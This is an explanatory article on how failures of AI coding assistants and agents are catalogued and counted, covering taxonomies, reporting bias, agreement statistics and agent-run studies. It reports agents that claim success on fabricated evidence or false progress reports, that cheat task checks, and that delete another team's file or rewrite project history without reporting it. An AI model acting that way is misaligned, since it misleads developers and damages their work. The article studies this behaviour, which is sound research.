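# How often AI coding assistants fail in each way: what developers' reports show and how to read them

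## What a count of AI coding failures measures

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to write or change software. A language model is a program that predicts text and code from patterns in very large collections of both. The first version of GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. With chat assistants, the programmer describes a task and copies the answer into a project. A coding agent is an assistant that edits files and runs commands itself over many steps, while the programmer gives instructions and checks the results. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are agents, and Copilot now has an agent mode.

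AI coding assistants write a good deal of working software. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 logged sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. On average, agents wrote 55% of the lines the developers saved to their projects, and in 41% of sessions the agents wrote nearly all of the saved lines.

Since about 2021, researchers have been cataloguing how AI coding assistants fail. A failure here is any departure from what the developer asked for or needed, whether or not anyone notices it. Each catalogue sorts a collection of failures into types and gives a figure for how common each type is. These figures are inconsistent across catalogues.

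Made-up functions, for example, account for very different shares of the failures counted in two studies. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi-Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) labelled the faults in three older models' answers to programming tasks. Objects that did not exist accounted for about 10% of the labels, and wrong or non-existent attributes of real objects for another 9%. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and traced only 22 of them, or 0.6%, to made-up features.

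The figures for wrong logic also vary between sources. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) catalogues problems drawn from developers' fixes, chats and interviews, and functional errors are the largest group, at 39%. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found faulty code in 18% of the failures visible in logged sessions, but in only 8% of those from command-line sessions. The figures for insecure code vary most. The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* from the security company Veracode found a known vulnerability in the output of about 44% of its test tasks, while security bugs make up 1.7% of the reports that Zhang and colleagues read.

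In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 studies and called the evidence fragmented because the studies use different datasets, methods and measures of quality. Some of the spread in reported results surely reflects real differences between tools, tasks and years, but a large part comes from how failures are counted.

### The three failures in code

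Tambon and colleagues printed this answer from Codex, an early OpenAI model (not today's agent of the same name). The task was to turn a list of file paths into search patterns.

```python
def make_find_paths(find_paths):
    return [find_path_to_glob(x) for x in find_paths]
```

The function `find_path_to_glob` does not exist. Many researchers call an invented function like this a hallucination. Invented packages, meaning libraries that nobody ever published, are the same type of failure. Python stops with an error when it reaches the call, but if the list is empty, it never reaches the call and the program appears to work.

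A logic error is code that runs but computes the wrong thing. The same model had to write a check for whether a host name refers to the computer the program is running on:

```python
def is_local(host):
    return host in ['localhost', '127.0.0.1', '::1']
```

The three entries are correct, but a computer also has its own network name. The function wrongly returns `False` for that name and gives no error message.

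Insecure code has a weakness that an attacker could use, even if it does what the developer asked. A textbook case looks up a user in a database:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

This works with an ordinary name. But someone who types `' OR '1'='1` into the name field gets every user in the table, because the database runs the typed text as part of the command.

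### From a failure to a number

Suppose an assistant writes all three snippets on the same afternoon. Each has several chances to drop out before it reaches a published percentage.

A developer can report a failure only after noticing it. The invented function is hard to miss because the program crashes on the first realistic input, and in a compiled language such as Java or Go it would not build at all. But an agent can run the program, read the error and fix the line before the developer looks. Tang and colleagues found that, among failures whose outcome was logged, agents had corrected about 20% of malformed commands and tool calls themselves, compared with 3% of failures overall.

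The logic error stays hidden until someone tries the computer's own name or traces a later fault back to the check. Asking the assistant again may not help. *Confident and Wrong*, a 2026 study of coding agents, found that a model's wrong fixes were nearly identical across five runs of the same task, which suggests that the model consistently misread the problem rather than failing by chance. Asking another model is only somewhat better. In the same study, GPT-5 and Llama 4 failed silently on many of the same tasks, and there were eight tasks that no model solved on any run.

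The database query can pass every ordinary test. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) documents 170 confirmed cases like this in agents' work. In 22 of them, the agent left out an entire security control that the task required but nothing in the existing code suggested. In another nine, the code looked secure by itself, but its safety depended on deployment conditions that the task did not specify. A developer who checks that the feature works would not discover either kind of problem that way.

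How many failures go unnoticed is uncertain, but a study of general chat gives a rough indication. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that contained a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% had plainly visible failures, and the remaining 9% were mixed. Newer models answering a sample of the same requests failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. Few of the original users had a compiler to help them, so the figure for code could well be lower. The 79% may also include users who noticed a mistake and left without mentioning it.

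Even when a developer notices a failure, it can be counted only if someone complains in the chat, files a bug, answers a survey or blames the assistant in a commit message, the short note saved with a set of changes. A developer who spots an invented function will often delete it and type the right call, which leaves no record. Tang and colleagues counted a failure only when the developer pushed back in the conversation, and they warn that this misses some types more than others. Developers tend to protest when an agent ignores an instruction, but fix a small coding mistake in the editor without comment. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that users rarely report in bug trackers that the model itself gave a wrong answer.

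Researchers then collect only part of what developers wrote down. They can't see private projects, their search terms miss some phrasings, and a study's own rules can exclude a whole type of failure. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies but excluded those mainly about security, reasonably, because other reviews already cover them. A reader who took the survey's categories as a complete list of failures would wrongly conclude that insecure code hardly matters.

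Researchers then label each failure using a taxonomy, which is a fixed set of types and the rules for assigning them. Depending on the taxonomy, the call to `find_path_to_glob` could be labelled an invented function, a build error or a functional bug. A failure can also get more than one label, as 38% of the faulty samples did in Tambon and colleagues' study.

What a percentage means depends on how it was calculated. Tambon and colleagues' ten percentages add up to 100, so they are evidently shares of all the labels. Tang and colleagues' percentages add up to about 131 because an episode with two labels counts in full under both. Gao and colleagues' 83% for functional bugs is the share of the studies they reviewed that mention such bugs. It doesn't measure how many bugs each study found.

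### Share, rate and severity

A share is the percentage of recorded failures that belong to one type. A rate is the number of failures of that type divided by the number of opportunities to fail, such as tasks, turns of conversation or lines of code. Veracode's 44% is a rate per test task and the 1.7% from the bug trackers is a share of reports, so the two figures cannot conflict, even if they were for the same tool.

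Comparing shares of failures can give the opposite result to comparing failure rates. Among the failures that Tang and colleagues found, agents had broken an explicit instruction in 49% of those from command-line sessions and 32% of those from code editors. But editor sessions had far more failures overall, 0.132 per user turn against 0.051 on the command line. Multiplying the figures reverses the order, giving roughly 4.3 broken instructions per hundred turns in editors and 2.5 on the command line. These estimates are crude because multiplying averages over sessions of very different lengths is imprecise.

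Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall failure rate per turn fell in these logs, while broken instructions and false progress reports grew as a share of failures. Because the overall rate fell, agents may have broken instructions less often than before, even though broken instructions made up a larger share of failures.

Rates, unlike shares, also allow a comparison with code that people write. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code before and after each commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by humans alone. These rates are measured per line of code, however, and cannot be converted directly into failures per task.

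Severity is separate from both. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 90.5% of failures took up the developer's effort or reduced their trust but didn't damage the system. Only 11 of 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work, which probably mattered more to the project's owner than a hundred misplaced brackets. Zhang and colleagues found that security bugs were the rarest type in the trackers they studied, and warned that they could leak private data.

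### Symptom and cause

A symptom is what went wrong, and a cause is why it went wrong. For `find_path_to_glob`, the symptom is a call to a function that does not exist. The cause might be that the model made up a plausible name, that it never wrote a helper function it had planned, or that the developer's request mentioned a function someone had removed. The first cause can also produce other symptoms, such as a made-up web address or a wrong setting in a configuration file.

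Some studies list hallucination as a type of bug, while Gao and colleagues treat it as a root cause that can produce several types. They note that few of the studies they reviewed explicitly identify it as the cause of the bugs they report. A percentage for "hallucination" may therefore cover much more than invented functions, or much less if the labeller files the resulting crashes under build errors.

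Symptoms are easier to establish than causes. Tang and colleagues labelled the two separately, and their human annotators agreed on the symptoms for 79% of a test sample but on the causes for only 65%. Half of the cause labels on faulty code said that the cause could not be determined from the log. The causes that could be determined sometimes lay partly with the developer. Of the cases in which an agent misread what the developer wanted, 44% were traced to a request that left out something important.

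### How reporting changes the shares

The losses between a failure and a report have a simple mathematical form. Let *p*ᵢ be the true share of type *i* among all failures, and let *r*ᵢ be its reporting probability, the chance that a failure of that type is noticed, recorded and collected. Then

reported share of type *i* = *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

where the sum in the denominator runs over all types. The reporting probability is itself a product: the chance that someone notices the failure, times the chance that a noticed failure leaves a record, times the chance that a researcher collects that record. A type that does badly at any one step ends up with a low *r*.

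Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 100 failures, 50 are logic errors, 30 are invented functions and 20 are insecure code.

| Failure type | True number | Reporting probability | Expected reports | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 50 | 30% | 15 | 34% |
| Invented function | 30 | 95% | 28.5 | 64% |
| Insecure code | 20 | 5% | 1 | 2% |

Logic errors are the most common failure, but in a catalogue built from these reports, invented functions would rank first by a wide margin. Insecure code makes up one in five failures but only about one in 45 reports.

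Low reporting does not by itself distort the shares. Halving all three probabilities would halve the number of reports but leave the last column unchanged, because the shares depend on the ratios between the probabilities, not their size. Collecting more reports would not remove the distortion either, because a catalogue of a million reports with these probabilities would show the same 64%.

Now suppose, again with hypothetical numbers, that the developers switch to an agent that runs its code and repairs most invented functions before anyone sees them, so that 10% of the invented functions in its first drafts lead to a report. The same 100 initial failures then lead to 19 reports, of which 15 (79%) are of logic errors, 3 (16%) of invented functions and 1 (5%) of insecure code.

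Nobody has measured these probabilities for the real catalogues, but a catalogue's method often shows whether they are high or low. Tambon and colleagues drew their samples from answers that had failed a task's tests. An invented function nearly always fails such tests, so its *r* is close to 1, while an insecure query that returns the right rows has an *r* close to 0. But the invented function has a low *r* in the bug trackers that Zhang and colleagues read, because few users would think to report it as a defect of the tool. The formula also assumes that every report describes a real failure and carries the right label. Neither assumption holds fully in practice. Tang and colleagues, for example, discarded 46% of the candidate failures that their software had extracted. Labelling errors need a separate correction.

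## How failures are sorted into types, and what test tasks show

Test tasks are the oldest source of figures on AI coding failures. Researchers give a model a programming problem, run its answer against tests, and sort the answers that fail into types. They know how many problems they set and can read every answer, so their counts don't depend on developers reporting failures. Sorting failures is harder than counting them, and two careful teams can get quite different distributions from the same failures.

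### Building the list of types

When no suitable list of failure types exists, researchers usually make one by open coding. "Coding" here means labelling data, and "open" means that the labellers make up the labels as they read. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* is a good example because Tambon and colleagues published a tally of every round of labelling.

Two doctoral students started with the same 33 of the 333 pieces of faulty code, and each independently wrote one or more labels for every piece. The team then met to compare the two sets, merge labels that meant the same thing and settle disagreements, with a third, senior researcher as tie-breaker. This pilot produced eight types. The students labelled the other 300 pieces in six batches of 50, with a meeting after each batch. They added a type for wrong attributes from the first batch and one for code that did something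 nobody had asked for from the second. When the list changed, they relabelled any earlier samples it affected. The whole process took about 108 person-hours.

The last four batches added no new types. Researchers call this saturation and treat it as a sign that the list is complete enough. As a rough check, if unlisted types made up a fraction *m* of the failures, the chance of drawing 200 samples without meeting any of them would be (1 − *m*)²⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *m* passes about 1.5%. So unlisted types are probably rare. This assumes that the labellers would recognise a new type when they saw one, but people given a list of ten types tend to fit whatever they see into one of them.

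Saturation also applies only to the collection studied. Tambon and colleagues left out functions that depend on other files in a project, because even a human programmer would struggle to write those from a short description. Tufano and colleagues, who worked from developers' fixes, chats and interviews, identified 87 types.

### Measuring agreement

Before any discussion, the two students had given the same labels to 258 of the 333 samples, or 77% (the paper gives 78.2%). Raw agreement can make a taxonomy look more reliable than it is, because some labels match by chance. If two labellers each picked labels at random, calling 90% of failures logic errors and 10% invented functions, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

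Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each type. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two labellers above agreed on 90% of cases, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only about 0.44.

In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) had two language models sort 1,100 failed runs by coding agents into five types. The models chose the same type for 784 runs, so *p*ₒ was 0.713. Kappa was 0.600, so *p*ₑ must have been about 0.28. With five types of unequal size, chance alone would have produced agreement on more than a quarter of the runs.

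Tambon and colleagues did not compute kappa. The standard formula needs a fixed list of types and one label per item, but their students were still creating the list and could give each item any number of labels.

A high kappa means that two labellers apply the rules in the same way, but both can still be wrong. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo used two Claude models as reviewers, and models from the same developer could easily make the same mistakes.

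### One bug under three schemes

A labeller who looks at the code would classify the call to `find_path_to_glob` as an invented function. In a compiled language, one who looks at the first symptom would classify it as a compile error. One who looks for the cause might write "missing context", because the model had only the name and description of the function it was asked to write and could not see which helper functions the project contained.

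All three labels are defensible. The table shows what each choice does to the distribution, using 100 invented failures.

| What went wrong | Number | By fault in the code | By first symptom | By cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a missing function; model could not see the project | 15 | Invented function | Compile error | Missing context |
| Call to a missing function; model could see the project | 5 | Invented function | Compile error | Model's mistake |
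| Missing bracket | 10 | Syntax error | Compile error | Model's mistake |
| Wrong result; request left out a rule | 25 | Logic error | Failed test | Missing context |
| Wrong result; request was complete | 45 | Logic error | Failed test | Model's mistake |

Invented functions make up 20% of failures when failures are sorted by fault. When failures are sorted by symptom, invented functions are grouped with other compile errors, which together make up 30%. When they are sorted by cause, 40% come from missing context, and most of those don't involve invented functions. A company that looked only at causes might spend its money on showing the model more of the project, while one that looked at symptoms would probably buy a better error checker.

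### The early catalogues

Tambon and colleagues took their samples from CoderEval, a set of programming tasks built from functions in real open-source projects. Two open models, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, and Codex, which powered the first GitHub Copilot, had each written ten answers to each of 230 Python tasks. The team removed correct answers and functions that depended on other project files, then drew the 333 samples from the remaining 1,997 faulty answers, in roughly equal numbers per model. All three models are long out of date, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

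The last column comes from a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers rated how often they encountered each pattern, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

| Pattern | Meaning | Share, all models | Share, Codex | Survey score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Code does something other than what the request meant | 20.8% | 15.0% | 2.9 |
| Missing corner case | Code works except for certain inputs | 15.3% | 23.5% | 3.2 |
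| Hallucinated object | Code uses something that does not exist | 9.6% | 10.5% | 2.8 |
| Incomplete generation | Code is empty or stops partway | 9.6% | 9.8% | 2.9 |
| Silly mistake | For example, both branches of a condition are the same | 9.6% | 7.8% | 2.4 |
| Wrong attribute | Code uses a wrong or non-existent attribute | 8.6% | 8.5% | 3.5 |
| Non-prompted consideration | Code adds a step nobody asked for | 8.1% | 11.8% | 2.7 |
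| Prompt-biased code | Code fits only the example in the request | 6.5% | 7.2% | 3.1 |
| Syntax error | Code breaks the language's grammar | 6.1% | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| Wrong input type | Code passes the wrong kind of data to a function | 5.9% | 2.6% | 2.6 |

Because these are shares of about 490 labels, misinterpretation makes up 21% of them but occurs in about 31% of the 333 samples.

Codex, the strongest of the three models, most often wrote code that was nearly right but failed on unusual inputs, while the other two most often misread the request. Failures like Codex's are harder to spot. In the survey, 53% of respondents gave missing corner cases one of the two highest scores for difficulty of diagnosis, while 79% gave hallucinated objects the lowest. If better models generally shift toward failures like Codex's, developers will be less likely to report the failures that remain.

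The survey only weakly supports the percentages. Tambon and colleagues compared the respondents' ranking of the ten patterns with the ranking in the test data. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.47 for Codex, 0.28 for PanGu-Coder and −0.18 for CodeGen. They describe the Codex result as similar to what practitioners see, but with only ten patterns, a correlation of 0.47 could easily arise by chance. Nearly all the respondents used ChatGPT, which was not among the models tested, and they used their own requests. Tambon and colleagues suggest that these differences explain some of the gaps between the rankings. For instance, the test tasks rarely included an example, so the models had little chance to copy one too closely.

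Flaws in the tasks may also have caused some of the failures. A stray line break in the description of one function, `force_string`, made it ambiguous, and up to 72% of the labels for that task were "missing corner cases". Another task's description asked for a different text conversion from the one its tests checked, and every faulty answer was classified as a misinterpretation. However, each of the three models produced at least one passing answer to that second task.

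Merging labels can also change which failure is most common. Hallucinated objects and wrong attributes are listed separately, though both can involve a name that the model made up. For PanGu-Coder, they account for 14.9% and 9.9% of labels. Together they would make up 24.8% and overtake misinterpretation, at 24.1%, as that model's most common failure. The merged group would be slightly too broad, because some wrong attributes exist but are the wrong choice.

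Purdue University's *LLM Code Error*, a catalogue made with three other universities, labels errors both by meaning, such as an incorrect condition or a missing step, and by location, which is the part of the code that would have to change, such as an `if` statement or a function name. Its charts appear to list the types from most to least common. In the list by meaning, going in the wrong logical direction comes first for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and undefined names come last. Undefined names are around the middle for the older open models CodeGen, InCoder and StarCoder. In the list by location, a wrong function name is among the top four types for CodeGen and InCoder, second to last for GPT-3.5, and absent for GPT-4.

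In both catalogues, the failures of stronger models from that period tended more towards plausible code that behaved wrongly. Neither catalogue gives failure rates, so they show only how each type's share of failures changed, not how often it occurred.

### Counting studies instead of bugs

A review of many catalogues may not solve the problem of small, dated samples. The December 2025 version of Gao and colleagues' survey covered 72 studies, fewer than the 126 behind the 83% figure for functional bugs given earlier. Fifty-six of the 72 studies described functional bugs, 32 described syntax bugs and 9 described hallucination.

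Like the 83%, these figures count studies, not bugs. A study like Tambon and colleagues' would add one to each of the three groups, even though theirs found about 50% more hallucinated objects than syntax errors. Functional bugs are also more likely to be counted, because most test tasks check whether code produces the right output, and anyone who runs such a test will find some code that fails. A study counts towards hallucination only if the researchers used that label or a similar one.

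The figures 56, 32 and 9 are therefore better evidence of what researchers looked for than of how models fail. This is especially true for insecure code, because the survey excluded security studies.

### Agents that got stuck

Labelling an agent's run is harder than labelling a single function, because a run can contain a hundred commands and several mistakes. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo tested three fairly small open models, each with six harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, runs its commands and controls when it stops. All 18 pairings attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python projects with tests to check each fix. Of the 1,800 runs, 1,100 failed.

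The reviewers went down a list of five rules and gave each failed run the first label that fitted.

| Order | Type | Rule | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange breakdown | A crash, lost change or broken tool call prevented a valid submission | 7.5% |
| 2 | No progress or out of budget | The run ended before the agent had finished its repair | 35.1% |
| 3 | Wrong location | The change touched none of the files in the project's own fix | 11.7% |
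| 4 | Insufficient validation | The agent claimed success without adequate checks | 12.8% |
| 5 | Wrong or incomplete fix | The change touched a relevant file but failed the tests | 32.9% |

The order of the rules strongly affects how common each type of failure appears to be. An agent that edits the wrong file, never runs a test and announces that the bug is fixed fits both rules 3 and 4, but is counted under rule 3 because that rule comes first. If rules 4 and 5 were swapped, almost every run labelled as insufficient validation would count as a wrong fix, because it had submitted a change that touched a relevant file and failed the tests. Wrong fixes would rise to about 46% and become the largest type, and insufficient validation would nearly disappear.

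The order of the two most common types is uncertain even under the current rules. There were 386 stuck runs and 362 wrong fixes, a gap of only 24, while the reviewers disagreed about 316 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two reviewers, settled those disagreements in a fresh session. Both types are common, but a different adjudicator might have reversed their order.

How often the second type occurs also depends on the limits set for each run. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo capped every run at about 262,000 tokens of generated text (a token is a short piece of a word), and each harness had further limits. They tightened some of the harness limits when runs took too long. Looser limits would presumably let some stuck runs finish their repairs, some correctly and some incorrectly.

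Every pairing of model and harness attempted 100 tasks, so a reader can convert each failure type's share of failures into a rate per 100 tasks. Comparing rates sometimes leads to a different conclusion than comparing shares. Devstral-Small failed from insufficient validation at similar rates under two harnesses, about 11 per 100 tasks with OpenHands and 9 with mini-SWE-agent. The shares differ more, at 24% and 12% of failures, because Devstral-Small left 46 tasks unsolved with OpenHands and 78 with mini-SWE-agent. The additional failures with mini-SWE-agent were mainly of other types, especially stuck runs.

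In other cases the difference is real. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, getting stuck accounted for 95% of failures under SWE-agent and 32% under OpenHands. Per 100 tasks, about 74 runs got stuck under SWE-agent and about 12 under OpenHands. Someone compiling a catalogue from SWE-agent runs alone would have blamed the model for a failure that came largely from its combination with SWE-agent.

### When a run goes wrong

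A failure's final label doesn't show when the trouble began. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. The runs combined three harnesses with seven models, most of them from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of these runs, 1,184 failed.

The researchers marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the outcome; the step after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, had gone off course for good by about step 12, and had shown a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

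In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed but printed nothing, and the agent carried on as if it had worked, building a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the project's history.

Measured within each run, the median gap in which someone could intervene was one step. Subtracting the overall medians gives five steps, but that isn't a reliable measure of the typical gap because the medians come from separate distributions. In 39% of failures there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

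Zhao, Li and colleagues also labelled the cause of each decisive error. The most common, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. In one example, an agent read the message `sudo: not found`, which means only that the `sudo` program is missing, and concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder. Missing knowledge of a tool or subject came next at 24.0%, followed by ignoring a stated requirement at 14.9%. Altogether, in 57.9% of the errors, the agent had the information it needed, or could have got it, and misused it. This group was the largest for all 21 combinations of model and harness, ranging from 44% to 80% of errors.

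Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these labels, and two people then checked each failed run independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. That is high for judgements about causes, perhaps partly because both people started from the same draft.

This list of causes doesn't include getting stuck, which was the largest type in Zhao, Poskitt and Lo's list. The two teams classified different aspects of a run. If an agent assumes the wrong folder and then repeats a useless command until its budget runs out, the failure counts as a false assumption in this list and as lack of progress in theirs. Zhao, Li and colleagues recorded repetition separately, as something agents do once a run is past recovery. In 15% of failures the agent mostly repeated the same approach, and in 24% it kept trying to fix the wrong problem.

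The teams also counted different things as failures. Zhao, Li and colleagues had 5,040 possible runs, from 240 tasks and 21 combinations, but excluded 1,197 that ended abnormally, mostly because of faults in the test equipment. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo counted such breakdowns as a separate type of failure. Zhao, Li and colleagues attributed 9.4% of errors to the environment or other causes, a share that would probably have been higher if they had done the same.

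Giving each failed run a single label can understate how common a behaviour is, even within one study. One study labelled each failed run by the agent's main behaviour after the point of no return, and 15% were labelled as claiming success with fabricated evidence. But agents fabricated evidence at some point in 26% of failed runs. The other runs with fabricated evidence got different labels because the agents spent more of their remaining steps on something else.

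### Rates of cheating

Fabricated evidence is close to what researchers call reward hacking, where an agent passes a task's check without doing the task properly. The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

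These figures are proper rates, unlike most in this field, because Gray Swan knows how many runs there were. Each model also faced the same scenarios, so readers can compare 0.8% with 62.8% directly.

The scenarios cover everyday tasks for an agent, only some of which resemble programming. Faisal describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts both crossing a boundary like this and tampering with the scorer as cheating, so its rates are higher than they would be under a narrower definition.

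Averaging over scenarios also hides how the cheating is distributed. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. Developers could probably avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for one type of task, but that wouldn't work for the second.

Knowing how many tasks were attempted doesn't prevent errors in counting the failures. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or model judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes them. This makes the count more reliable for the planted shortcuts, though an agent may still find one that nobody planted.

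### The same task, many agents

Running many agents on the same task lets researchers separate the effects of task difficulty from those of agent behavior. Earlier studies had often found that longer runs were more likely to fail, which could mean that agents hurt their chances by carrying on too long. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, checked this with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. When they compared runs on the same task, the failed runs tended to be shorter. The earlier pattern had appeared because agents take longer on hard tasks and also fail them more often. On the same task, agents that gathered information before editing and spent more effort on checking succeeded more often.

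Developers' reports could hardly have shown this, because a developer normally gives a job to one agent and no one finds out how 18 others would have done on it.

The same table of results includes 55 tasks, out of 500, that no agent solved. Twelve of these needed changes of ten lines or fewer in a single file. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution for high-density screens and then saved the doubled value, so every save and reload doubled it again. The project's fix is three lines long, and human annotators had estimated that the task would take under 15 minutes. The best agent on each of the 12 tasks found the right file, and in ten cases edited it, but none produced a correct fix. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute these failures to gaps in the agents' understanding of the software's structure and subject matter. They used results available by early 2026, and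 newer agents may do better.

Full logs also record mistakes that don't show in the finished work. In 71% of the successful runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues examined, the agent recovered from at least one error. A developer who saw only the results of those runs would have had no errors to report.

However, test tasks represent everyday programming work poorly. Most of the tasks here come from public Python projects or sets of exercises, and the tests define what counts as correct. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo removed edits to tests, some configuration files and temporary scripts before grading, so an agent could pass even if it left unwanted files in the project. They note that the grade doesn't measure how easy the code would be to maintain, which a colleague reviewing the change would care about.

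In test tasks, the agent also gets all its instructions at the start. Nobody interrupts to say that the plan has changed, that the last edit broke something, or that it must stop touching a certain file. Ignoring a requirement in the original description was the decisive error in 14.9% of the failures that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied, but test tasks can't measure how often agents ignore requirements that developers add later.

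## Failures that developers record in fixes, chats and interviews

Developers working on their own projects run into problems that no test covers, and some leave a record of them. They may blame Copilot in the commit message for a fix, tell ChatGPT that its last answer was broken, or describe the problem to an interviewer months later. Tufano and colleagues collected all three kinds of record for their November 2026 study and labelled them using one list of 87 types, so readers can compare the sources directly. The team also mapped five earlier taxonomies onto the list, and none covered more than 30% of it.

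### Fixes that blame an AI tool

The team searched GitHub for commit messages that attribute a fix to a problem in AI-generated code and found 914 commits. Of these, 131 were no longer accessible and 68 were duplicates. Two people read each of the remaining 715. They rejected 485 as false alarms and kept the 230 (32%) that fixed an AI tool's mistake.

Many of the genuine fixes are small. One developer complained that Copilot "was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason". In another project, Copilot updated the encryption library OpenSSL from version 3.5.1 to 3.5.2 but made up the new checksum, a long string that a script uses to confirm it has downloaded the right file. The version number was correct, so the script would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it. A third developer blamed Copilot "and my poor review skills" for a call to `selectRelevantChunks()` where the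 program needed `selectChunks()`. Both functions exist, so the labellers recorded the error as a wrong choice of function rather than an invented function.

Searches of this kind normally return a high proportion of false matches. For *Developers and Generative AI*, an overlapping team (Tufano, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) searched commits, issues and pull requests for any mention of ChatGPT or Copilot and got almost 1.2 million results. Even after automatic filtering, only 343 of the 728 ChatGPT mentions the team read, and 281 of the 933 Copilot mentions, described a developer using the tool for programming work. Many of the original results came from projects that offer ChatGPT to their own users as a feature. The team also warns that developers may disclose AI help mainly where they consider it acceptable, which would bias the picture of use.

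The 230 fixes are very few compared with the amount of code that AI tools were writing. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a snapshot of public code from October 2025 and found at least 850,157 commits by Claude Code and 1,127,201 by Copilot's agent. That is about 8,600 agent commits for every fix in which developers blame an AI tool, but the ratio isn't a failure rate, because some of them blame chat or autocomplete tools, which often leave no trace in a project's history. The code editor Cursor, for example, had settings files in 28,909 projects in an earlier snapshot, but Khosravani and Mockus could not attribute any commits to it. Without knowing how much code these tools wrote, nobody can work out how often it needed fixing.

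A fix appears in the sample only if the developer knew that the faulty code came from an AI tool and was willing to write that down. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, asked 111 developers whether they label such code in their projects. They found that 13.5% always do, 63.1% sometimes do and 23.4% never do. Some who don't label it said they had modified the code extensively. If that is common, the code that needed the most correction may be the least likely to be labelled. The survey was about labelling code, though, and developers annoyed about a bug may behave differently.

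Commits also leave out mistakes that the assistant corrects before it commits its work. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) followed the development of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude. In 15 of the 105 episodes of code writing for which logs survived (14%), a test failed because of a real mistake, and Claude fixed it before committing anything. Eight of the mistakes were in new tests, four were in the program itself, and in the other three Claude had changed the program correctly but not updated an old test. This was one project with one developer, so the percentage could be quite different elsewhere.

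The commits that Tufano and colleagues studied end in October 2025, so they predate the current models.

### Chats that contain an apology

ChatGPT users can share a conversation through a public link, and developers sometimes paste these links into code files, commit messages and bug reports. *DevGPT* (2023) gathered a few thousand such links from GitHub and Hacker News, a technology forum. Tufano and colleagues later collected 6,491 conversations from GitHub in the same way. Filters reduced these to 3,909 and then to 299. To stay in the sample, a conversation had to contain code and an apology from ChatGPT, and have at most 19 exchanges (a developer's message and ChatGPT's reply).

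The 299 conversations contained 1,863 exchanges. An exchange counted as genuine if ChatGPT apologised for a coding mistake or the developer pointed one out, and the labellers could see the mistake in the code from the previous exchange. That left 453 exchanges. In one, the developer pasted the error message "firstBatch.items is not iterable". ChatGPT apologised and added a check that the list existed before the program went through it. The labellers classified this as a missing edge case.

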